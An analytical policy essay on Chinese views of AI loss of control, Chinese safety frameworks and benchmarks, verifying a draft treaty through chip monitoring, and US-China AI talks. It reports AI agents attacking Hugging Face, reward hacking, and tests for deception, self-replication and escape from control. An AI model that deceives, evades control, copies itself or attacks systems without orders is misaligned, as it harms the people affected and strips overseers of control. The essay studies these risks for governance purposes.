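Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, left the same conference doubting that loss of control was a priority. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that contacts close to China's regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and information control. He concludes that proposals framed around loss of control are unlikely to win support. He thinks Beijing might be more open to cooperating against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, although he found that Chinese officials and laboratories paid relatively little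 attention to weapons of mass destruction.

Graylin says the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome. They define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. People who imagine AGI as a capable employee may struggle to picture it taking over.

Two of his co-authors were more impressed by the change in Beijing's thinking. Paul Triolo writes that *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability in China, but this is beginning to change. He calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and says a leading AI safety researcher joked that they "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke thinks the inherent risks Xi described overlap with Western worries about misalignment, though the language differs.

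They may all be right, because they paid attention to different people. Graylin reports on regulators and commercial laboratories, while Triolo focuses on the institutes that test AI. Regulators also need time to turn a leader's speech into policy, so conversations that week would mostly have reflected their old priorities. On 10 September Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Graylin's forecast now looks less likely to be right than it did in July, although flagging a risk commits a regulator to very little.

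### Frameworks and tests

The technical committee TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, began writing about loss of control before Xi did. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This scenario is much closer to what Western researchers fear than anything in Xi's speech.

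Version 2.0 followed a year later and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. In his commentary on this version, Wang called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They describe the framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, which is not the same as what the Politburo thinks. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026.

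None of this is binding on companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the Cyberspace Administration had not hurried to make new binding law after its rules on generative AI. Instead, it keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates.

TC260's guidelines on emergency response, published on 22 September 2025, set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they provide a foundation for handling emergencies but do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced AI. An official could use them to grade a data leak, but they would help much less with an AI that resisted being switched off.

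In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. His deputies' institutions include the cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry, so the group covers both meanings of *anquan*, safety and security. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's six priorities for the year include the safety of AI agents and of chatbots that imitate people, but do not mention loss of control by name. A later report on standards for agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, proposes limits on how far agents can act alone and ways for people to intervene. It focuses mainly on more ordinary risks, such as leaked data and agents using tools without permission.

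The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research arm, has done the most to make loss of control measurable. It launched an AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 to test whether models produced prohibited content, resisted attempts to trick them and behaved safely in applications. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Three months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control of AGI a "medium-low" priority. That rating is compatible with the new tests, since organisations often test for risks they think are unlikely.

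CAICT had announced tests for only some of these risks in the first half of 2026, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run the rest and publish the results. The first results of the year were for AI agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. In 2025 CAICT had published results only on invented facts and the security of coding models, even though its original benchmark covered more. It also does not name the models it tests, so a company with poor results suffers little embarrassment.

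### What companies must do, and what they volunteer

China's binding rules for chatbots mostly concern the content they produce and how they affect users. Rules on human-like chatbots that took effect in July 2026 include a ban on AI partners for minors. In October 2025, China passed a revision that added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI found that this created no new binding duties for developers.

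Legal scholars want to go further, though their proposals are not binding. In early 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a new version of its model AI law, which would make developers monitor and assess catastrophic risks from "technical loss of control" or failures that spread from one system to another. Another group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, listed loss of control among the extreme risks that the law should address.

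By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary commitments on AI safety, up from 17 when CAICT and an industry alliance introduced the commitments. The signatories promise to test their models and prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the text doesn't define those risks. Concordia AI found the companies' descriptions of what they were doing fairly generic. The number of signatories therefore doesn't show how many companies test for loss of control or would publish the results. Another 13 companies signed commitments on agents in early February 2026.

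The strongest Chinese work on severe risks comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for strategic deception, self-replication and AI that conducts AI research without human control. In a technical report, the laboratory and its partners tested 18 leading models for signs of crossing those lines. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to companies' models before release. It also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

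Companies began to show more caution in the second half of 2026. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. DeepSeek worked on stopping agents from "reward hacking", or scoring well in training without doing the task properly. Reward hacking is a small-scale case of AI acting against its makers' intentions, but DeepSeek would want to prevent it even without any concern about superintelligence, because customers don't want agents that cheat.

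### Cheap and costly signals

A signal is good evidence of a belief only if people without the belief would be unlikely to send it. Suppose an American analyst initially sees a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders seriously fear AI escaping human control. She thinks leaders with this fear would give a speech like Xi's 90 per cent of the time, and unworried leaders who wanted to look responsible would give one 60 per cent of the time. The speech should raise her estimate to about 39 per cent.

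Suppose she also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that frightened leaders would, by the end of 2026, give a regulator the power to block dangerous models, and a 5 per cent chance that unworried leaders would. If Beijing had done this and Xi had said nothing, her estimate would rise from 30 to 77 per cent. If Xi gave the speech but no regulator got the power, her estimate would be about 29 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a striking speech with little binding action behind it should not change an outsider's mind much.

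| Signal | What it costs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech | Little abroad, but it puts pressure on ministries at home | He thinks the danger worth raising |
| Framework 2.0 and voluntary commitments | Little, since companies can ignore them | Advisers take loss of control seriously |
| CAICT's new tests | Staff and computing time | Part of the state wants to measure the danger |
| Content rules for chatbots | Delay and expense for developers | Leaders fear losing political control |
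| New limits on AI exports | Customers and influence abroad | Leaders fear misuse, or fear helping rivals |
| Power to block models that might escape control | Delays for China's best companies | Would be strong evidence of fear, but Beijing has not created it |

Xi's speech carries somewhat more weight than the same speech would from a Western politician. Chinese officials study the general secretary's words and use them to justify budgets, rules and research programmes. A regulator who wants tougher tests can now quote him, and a company that objects has a weaker case. State media had also allowed some discussion of the danger before he spoke. In February 2026 a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi for an article that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026).

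Beijing's support for open-weight models is evidence that China's leaders don't seriously fear AI escaping control. Once a company has released a model's parameters, neither the company nor the government can recall it or stop people from removing its safeguards. Xi praised open source in the first of his speech's four points, just before he discussed safety. Schaefer thinks Xi isn't ready to give up the chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Xi may believe that current models are too weak to escape control, in which case his support for openness should fade as they improve.

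New Chinese controls on AI exports, announced by October 2026, could be an early sign of this, but Concordia AI did not think they would end open-weight releases. Their purpose is also unclear. When the press reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on China's best models, Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about alignment or about foreigners getting hold of Chinese technology. Either worry could lead Beijing to let foreigners use a model through a Chinese company's servers but stop the company from publishing its parameters. If Beijing also delayed the model's release inside China, protecting trade secrets would explain little of the decision.

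### What the leaders probably believe

China's leaders probably think that AI systems which act on their own are a real and growing problem, and that good regulation can deal with it. This fits Ding's remark about brakes, the standards for agents, and Xi's July speech, which compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". It also explains why they have funded tests and monitoring without slowing their companies down.

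There is much stronger evidence that China's leaders fear AI could weaken their own authority than that they fear it could escape human control altogether and endanger humanity. They have probably heard scientists argue that AI could escape control, and the advisers who write TC260's frameworks take that argument seriously. But the restrictions that cost Chinese companies the most still deal mainly with political content.

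Chinese leaders' concern grew between early 2025 and late 2026. Ding talked about reckless competition, and Xi later spoke of losing control of AI itself. Xi spoke three days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so his warning was not a reaction to it. The attack may have influenced what Chinese regulators said in September.

Leaders who believe this would have good reason to agree to share warnings about incidents or compare tests for deception. They would have less reason to accept limits, because China could take every measure Xi listed by itself. Beijing needs American restraint only if it thinks an American system could escape and do damage in China. Xi didn't say in his speech whether he has considered that possibility.

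## Whether limits could be verified in China and would be kept

Even if Chinese leaders wanted American restraint, they would need to check that American companies were complying, and Washington would need to check Chinese ones. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run doesn't shake the ground or leave fallout, but it does require a large number of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. Most plans for verifying limits therefore start with the chips.

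*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty of this kind, written for MIRI. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

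### Finding the chips

The treaty measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Members would have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily, and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily, from their size, heat and power lines. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Large construction projects can be spotted even in remote parts of China. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 unannounced missile silos under construction in Gansu province.

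A government could avoid building anything so conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and that about 500 existing data centres have a capacity of more than ten megawatts. Twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s, in different cities, might train a model together. If this cost 30 per cent more than using one site, a state that wanted to cheat could easily pay. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings.

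Nvidia's records would show the chips it sold legally in China but not those smuggled in, which Scher and colleagues estimate at between 100,000 and one million H100s. American officials also could not check the output of China's own chip factories without Beijing's help. Five thousand hidden chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days, but a run a hundred times larger would take them nearly eight months. Inspectors might therefore miss a single breach and still have time to discover a serious programme.

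### Declaring and inspecting

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would give a joint technical body a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type and number, and their serial numbers where available. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to monitored sites, but could keep using them remotely. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and watch the doors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for up to thirteen years and x-ray some of the vehicles that left.

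The timetable is optimistic. According to an appendix, inspectors would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. But finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take up to two years, so both countries could miss the 120-day deadline even if no one tried to cheat.

The serial numbers would embarrass Beijing, because Nvidia could check them against its records and help trace smuggled chips to the Chinese companies that bought them. Companies that expected American sanctions would be tempted to hide the chips that inspectors most wanted to find. Washington would probably have to promise an amnesty first.

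### Checking what the chips compute

Under the treaty, companies could keep running finished models (inference) but could not train large new ones. Both use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors can't tell which one a machine is doing just by looking at it. Scher and Thiergart assess several methods for telling the two apart.

| Method | How it works | Time needed, as estimated in 2024 | Main cost |
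|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors check identifying numbers | Under a year | Foreigners enter the data centre |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Too little data passes for a large joint training run | Under a year | Some permitted uses, such as video, may suffer |
| Power and network signatures | Inspectors compare readings with a record of approved work | Under two years | Inspectors must see the code at first |
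| Re-running samples | A data centre that both sides trust repeats part of a declared job | One to five years | A leak would expose models and data |
| Tamper-proof boxes | A second processor monitors or restricts the chip | Two to five years | Both sides must trust the hardware |

A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress on chips with built-in monitoring and still expected them to take two to five years.

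An operator could combine these methods to show that its chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little was left for a prohibited run. Researchers call this compute accounting. With a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the accounts would have to cover almost all of the chips' time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches that limit in 1.2 days, so an operator that accounted for 99 per cent of a year's chip time would still have enough left for three prohibited runs.

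Slow links avoid this problem, because chips that can't exchange data quickly can't train together efficiently, even when they are otherwise idle. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of around 128 chips. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or a second method to enforce the MIRI limit.

If no method gave inspectors enough confidence, owners would have to switch their chips off. Beijing would find that hard to accept, given its plans to spread AI through the economy.

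The Chinese government also distrusts chips that can transmit information about their users. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed fitting exported chips with location tracking, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in its H20 chip. Chinese engineers would probably have to help design any monitoring device before their government allowed it in a data centre.

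### People who would know

A secret project needs engineers, and one of them might reveal it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist, defected to Britain and revealed a huge biological weapons programme that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. Western governments had suspected a programme but badly underestimated it.

Relatively few people can build a leading model. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 177 contributors to Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 authors on Moonshot's Kimi K2 paper. American inspectors could interview many of them, and would notice if dozens at once changed jobs or stopped publishing. But the treaty would let Chinese officials oversee the interviews, and few engineers would accuse their government in front of its representatives.

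Members would also have to void secrecy agreements that stop people from reporting violations, ban retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These promises would be hard to keep in China. The counter-espionage law, which Beijing tightened in 2023, covers any documents or data related to national security, and asylum wouldn't help whistleblowers who couldn't leave the country. The CIA has struggled to protect its own informants there, and the Chinese authorities reportedly killed or imprisoned about twenty of them between 2010 and 2012.

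One clause would make the danger worse by requiring the technical body to pass everything it received to both governments unfiltered, even though it would also have to protect whistleblowers' identities. A report about a data centre that only thirty people had entered could identify its author even if it named no one. A Chinese engineer might be safer going to the CIA, which would then hesitate to share the tip with an organisation whose files Beijing could read.

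### What Beijing would gain, lose and reveal

| Clause | Gain | Loss | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | American companies stop building larger models | Chinese companies can't train another model as large as DeepSeek-V3 | Code and data for runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Register of chip clusters | The same information about America | Freedom to move chips without approval | Military computing and smuggled chips |
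| Monitoring of chip factories | Easier purchases of foreign AI chips | An American veto on imports of chipmaking equipment | How many usable chips China makes |
| Limits on research | American laboratories stop too | Progress in chipmaking and AI methods | Who works on what |
| Council with two founding members | Equal rank with Washington, and a veto | Some credibility as a champion of equal rights for all countries | Little |
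| "Protective actions" against violators | A recognised right to disable American projects | The right to retaliate for justified attacks on its own | What its spies know, if it acts |
| Withdrawal after a year's notice | A warning if Washington leaves | Its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, if it leaves | Where that equipment is |

The rule on chip sales would probably attract Beijing most. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, so joining would remove most of the chip restrictions.

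In return, China would have to stop improving its own chips. The treaty restricts research into better AI chip designs and better ways of making the chips, because more efficient chips would be easier to hide. Chinese factories, which are behind Taiwan's, would have to stay behind. Beijing has spent years trying to end its dependence on foreign chips, and would very likely see this as permanent containment. Negotiators could let Chinese factories catch up under inspection, but each improvement would shorten the time China needed to build a superintelligence if it left the treaty.

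China could also block the inspections that the United States would want most. Members could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But the council decides by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Inspections are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the clause, because they go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop them. But no member of that convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

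The same rule would affect protective actions, which range from sabotage to air strikes. The council would review each attack, but it could find an American strike unjustified only with American consent. China would get the same protection for its own attacks, but its leaders might not think this made up for agreeing in advance that foreigners could bomb its data centres.

Taiwan would also need some role because of its chip factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement. Beijing has tolerated it for decades, but Taipei might well refuse to admit Chinese inspectors to its chip factories.

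Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once, so they outline stages leading up to it. China and the United States would first build on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and AI with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Beijing could agree to this without revealing anything. The two countries would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres, and notify each other of large training runs. Beijing might object that this would give the Pentagon a list of targets before the United States had accepted any limits. The countries would negotiate limits and test inspection methods only in the third stage, and Chinese officials would have good reason to ask for both sooner.

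### China's arms-control record

China made similar choices about nuclear weapons when it was far behind the leading powers. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. China, which had not yet tested one, called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve a superpower monopoly and proposed a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb less than fifteen months later.

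China also denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. It joined in 1992, when it had a reliable arsenal and membership confirmed its status as a nuclear power. In September 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, two months after announcing that it had finished its own testing. By then China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Neither country has ratified the test ban.

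China has thus tended to refuse limits that would lock it into an inferior position, and to accept them once it had what it needed, which was much less than parity with the superpowers. For decades it kept at most a few hundred nuclear warheads, while they had tens of thousands. In 2020, when the United States wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia, a senior Chinese official said his country would gladly do so if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

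Judging by this record, Beijing might accept the MIRI treaty's ceiling on training. The ceiling would apply equally to DeepSeek and OpenAI, at a level that Chinese companies have already passed. The treaty's freeze on chipmaking looks much more like the nuclear test ban that China rejected in 1963.

China's past decisions on treaties are a limited guide, because each also had other causes. When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it was trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings, and France was joining too. China was also an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and has since accepted hundreds of inspections. That treaty has the same rules for every member, so Beijing may have objected to the earlier nuclear treaties more because their terms were unequal than because China was behind.

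The nuclear comparison may also be too hopeful. A few hundred warheads can deter an enemy with thousands, but nobody knows whether the second-best AI could deter a superintelligence. If it couldn't, Chinese leaders might never feel their AI was powerful enough for them to stop advancing it.

China's behaviour since it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 is somewhat reassuring. It has announced no nuclear tests since then, even though it never ratified the treaty. In 2020 the American State Department questioned whether China was conducting very small explosions at its Lop Nur test site, but it published no proof. Inspectors couldn't settle the matter because the treaty has not taken effect.

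China's suspension of nuclear talks in July 2024, over American arms sales to Taiwan, is a worse sign. The suspension didn't stop any inspections, but an agreement on AI would depend on constant inspections of data centres, which Beijing could halt during a crisis. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear bases in 2022, during the war in Ukraine. If Beijing did the same in a crisis over Taiwan, Washington would be unable to check Chinese data centres when it was most worried about them.

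### Compliance inside China

The Standing Committee can stop a Chinese industry much faster than a president could stop an American one. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In May 2021 the government ordered a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, which, like AI, uses warehouses full of specialised chips. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 44 per cent that month to about zero in July.

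By September it was back to about 22 per cent, apparently because many miners had gone underground. Powerful officials had helped some of them. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity. To hide this, he had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the company's power use. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for abuse of power and taking bribes.

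Local leaders would have similar reasons to protect an AI company, which brings investment, tax revenue and prestige. They could also hide it more easily by calling it an ordinary cloud-computing business. A life sentence would deter many officials, but Beijing would still need a way to catch the others. When local governments concealed air pollution in the 2010s, Beijing bypassed them by sending its own inspectors. It could do the same for AI. It might even find foreign inspectors useful for exposing local cheating, though it would surely want to see their evidence before Washington did.

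State companies can also undermine agreements. In 1995, three years after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American government discovered that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan 5,000 magnets for equipment used to enrich uranium. China said its central government had not known about the sale. The United States accepted this, and in 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. Under an agreement on AI, American officials would often have to decide whether China's central government was behind a violation.

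Central authority helps to suppress local cheating, but it would also help the leadership to cheat. No court, opposition party or independent newspaper in China could expose a secret project that the Standing Committee had ordered, and the Cyberspace Administration doesn't supervise the army. The MIRI treaty would let automated monitoring replace some foreign inspection at sensitive sites, but a government that wanted to break the agreement would probably use one of those sites.

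### Models that nobody can recall

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many were open-weight, so no treaty could recall them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but ban further training of them that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

China's support for open-weight models makes this problem worse every year. If the two countries signed an agreement in 2028, anyone could build on the best model that Chinese companies had released by then. Beijing could help by stopping Chinese companies from releasing their strongest models long before an agreement, but China would lose foreign users while American companies could still compete for them.

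Better algorithms also weaken controls on chips. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²². Sixteen H100s, which the owner would not have to declare, could train it in 27 days instead of two years. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers.

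This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. But a few people with ordinary computers could discover a better algorithm, and they would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. Breakthroughs can also come suddenly. One study estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that existing models were too weak at AI research for their everyday use to be dangerous. Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up the development of its successors by the summer of 2026 casts doubt on this assumption. If released models can do such research, governments would have to monitor what people ask models to do, as well as the training of new ones. The Chinese state already watches chatbots closely for political reasons, so it might find this easier than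 the United States would, where many people would regard such monitoring as an intolerable invasion of privacy.

### Whether Washington would keep its word

Beijing has its own reasons to distrust Washington. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. It blamed Russian violations for the 2019 withdrawal, but Iran was complying when the United States left the nuclear agreement. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. A president could sign a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it.

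American law would cause further difficulties. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take over private chips if it paid compensation. Limits on research might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, and courts have never settled whether the government may declare a private person's ideas about nuclear weapons secret. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies as a good precedent, but Chinese negotiators would point out that it lets the president refuse any inspection he thinks might threaten national security.

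There would also be far more to inspect in America, because it leads in computing power. But China would have some advantages as an inspector. American companies announce their data centres to investors, journalists investigate them, and employees often complain in public. Suppose satellites, sales records and informants each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret American project. All three would miss it about 34 per cent of the time, which is below the 42 per cent that the trailing state could tolerate in one version of the invented model. But a project on a military base, with chips bought through a classified programme and staff with security clearances, might escape all three.

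Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of their draft. Each government could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless both governments kept renewing their licences. Either measure would make it much harder to leave the agreement and race. But either would also let Beijing shut down American data centres, or Washington Chinese ones, on the first day of a war over Taiwan, so neither military is likely to accept it.

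## What negotiations have produced since 2023

American and Chinese negotiators have not publicly discussed switches of that kind, or any limit on training. Since 2023 their governments have agreed to talk about AI, to tell each other about serious incidents, and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. These agreements are risk management, because either country could keep all of them and still build the most powerful AI it can.

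| Meeting | What came out of it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A shared warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | A declaration without duties |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of concerns | Separate accounts by each government |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should decide whether to use nuclear weapons | A political statement that nobody can check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise of official talks on AI | A Chinese announcement and informal American remarks |
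| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Written statements by each government |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent |

None of these is a treaty, and neither government would break international law by ignoring them.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misuse them or the models fail to follow human intentions. China had therefore endorsed a warning about losing control of AI almost three years before Xi gave his own. But it sent only a deputy minister, Wu Zhaohui, to the summit. The next day, a smaller group of governments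 that did not include China agreed to work on testing models before their release.

China also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In that statement, 27 countries and the European Union proposed to work out together when a model's risks would become severe, such as when it could evade human oversight. In Paris in February 2025, China endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. This is thin evidence, but Beijing has been more willing to endorse texts about access to AI than joint work on danger thresholds. A government can refuse to sign a statement for many reasons, including its relations with the hosts.

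Xi and Biden agreed on official talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, led the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on chips and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls the results modest and treats the nuclear statement of November 2024 as the most significant advance.

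Biden and Xi made that statement in Lima, affirming that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to make the decision, and neither can inspect the other's command systems. But it was specific, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

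After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it. Beijing evidently wanted people to know about the talks. At that stage the two governments shared a worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). They can cooperate against criminals even if neither thinks that AI could escape human control.

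Officials prepared the next step during trade negotiations, so the most senior American involved was Bessent, the treasury secretary. Berkowitz reports that on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent focused on setting up a channel for incidents. He was also working on tariffs that weekend. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise describes these exchanges as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

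After the summit, each government published its own version of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
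| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI-related incidents" |

Apart from the American name for AI, the two texts match so closely that officials had probably agreed on the wording. This is evidence that both governments meant the same thing, though they promised little. Neither text mentions human control, testing or dangerous capabilities, and neither names the officials who will attend. Both refer to the "next" meeting, so the two governments apparently counted an earlier exchange, perhaps the weekend talks, as the first.

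Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Soon afterwards, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). This focus on progress in AI would suit a government that hoped the talks might eventually loosen restrictions on its technology.

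### What an incident channel would need

Berkowitz found that nobody had said which incidents would count. Governments solved this problem for nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. They negotiated a convention that requires a country to report a reactor accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, including when and where it happened. China and the United States both belong to it. A similar rule for AI might cover any system that copied itself to foreign computers without permission, or any cyberattack that an AI began without human orders.

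A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have often withheld communication when they are angry, whereas American officials see it as most useful during a crisis. If Beijing did the same with AI, the channel would fail when relations were at their worst.

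Private companies would usually learn of an incident before their governments did, a problem that the nuclear convention largely avoids. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, even OpenAI did not know at first that the agents were its own. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about, so the channel would need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents quickly. Companies might resist if they expected their government to pass the details to a rival.

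### What Bessent expected

Bessent described the American plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

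Exchanging test methods would go well beyond the September texts. If American engineers had a good way of detecting deception in a model, Chinese laboratories could use it without learning how to build a better model. Some tests are harder to share. A test of how well a model designs cyberattacks could help its recipients improve that ability, and the results would reveal how far ahead the other side was.

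Bessent said only that the United States "expected" these exchanges, and Beijing has published nothing confirming them. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. His phrase about misunderstanding suggests he saw the dialogue partly as a way to ease the security dilemma.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, and also had Iran, Taiwan and farm exports to discuss. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but when the interviewer asked what "minimum" meant, he said they had not got into the definition. The Reuters account of the interview, in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, includes the same answer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported Trump's comments as an agreement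 to establish guardrails.

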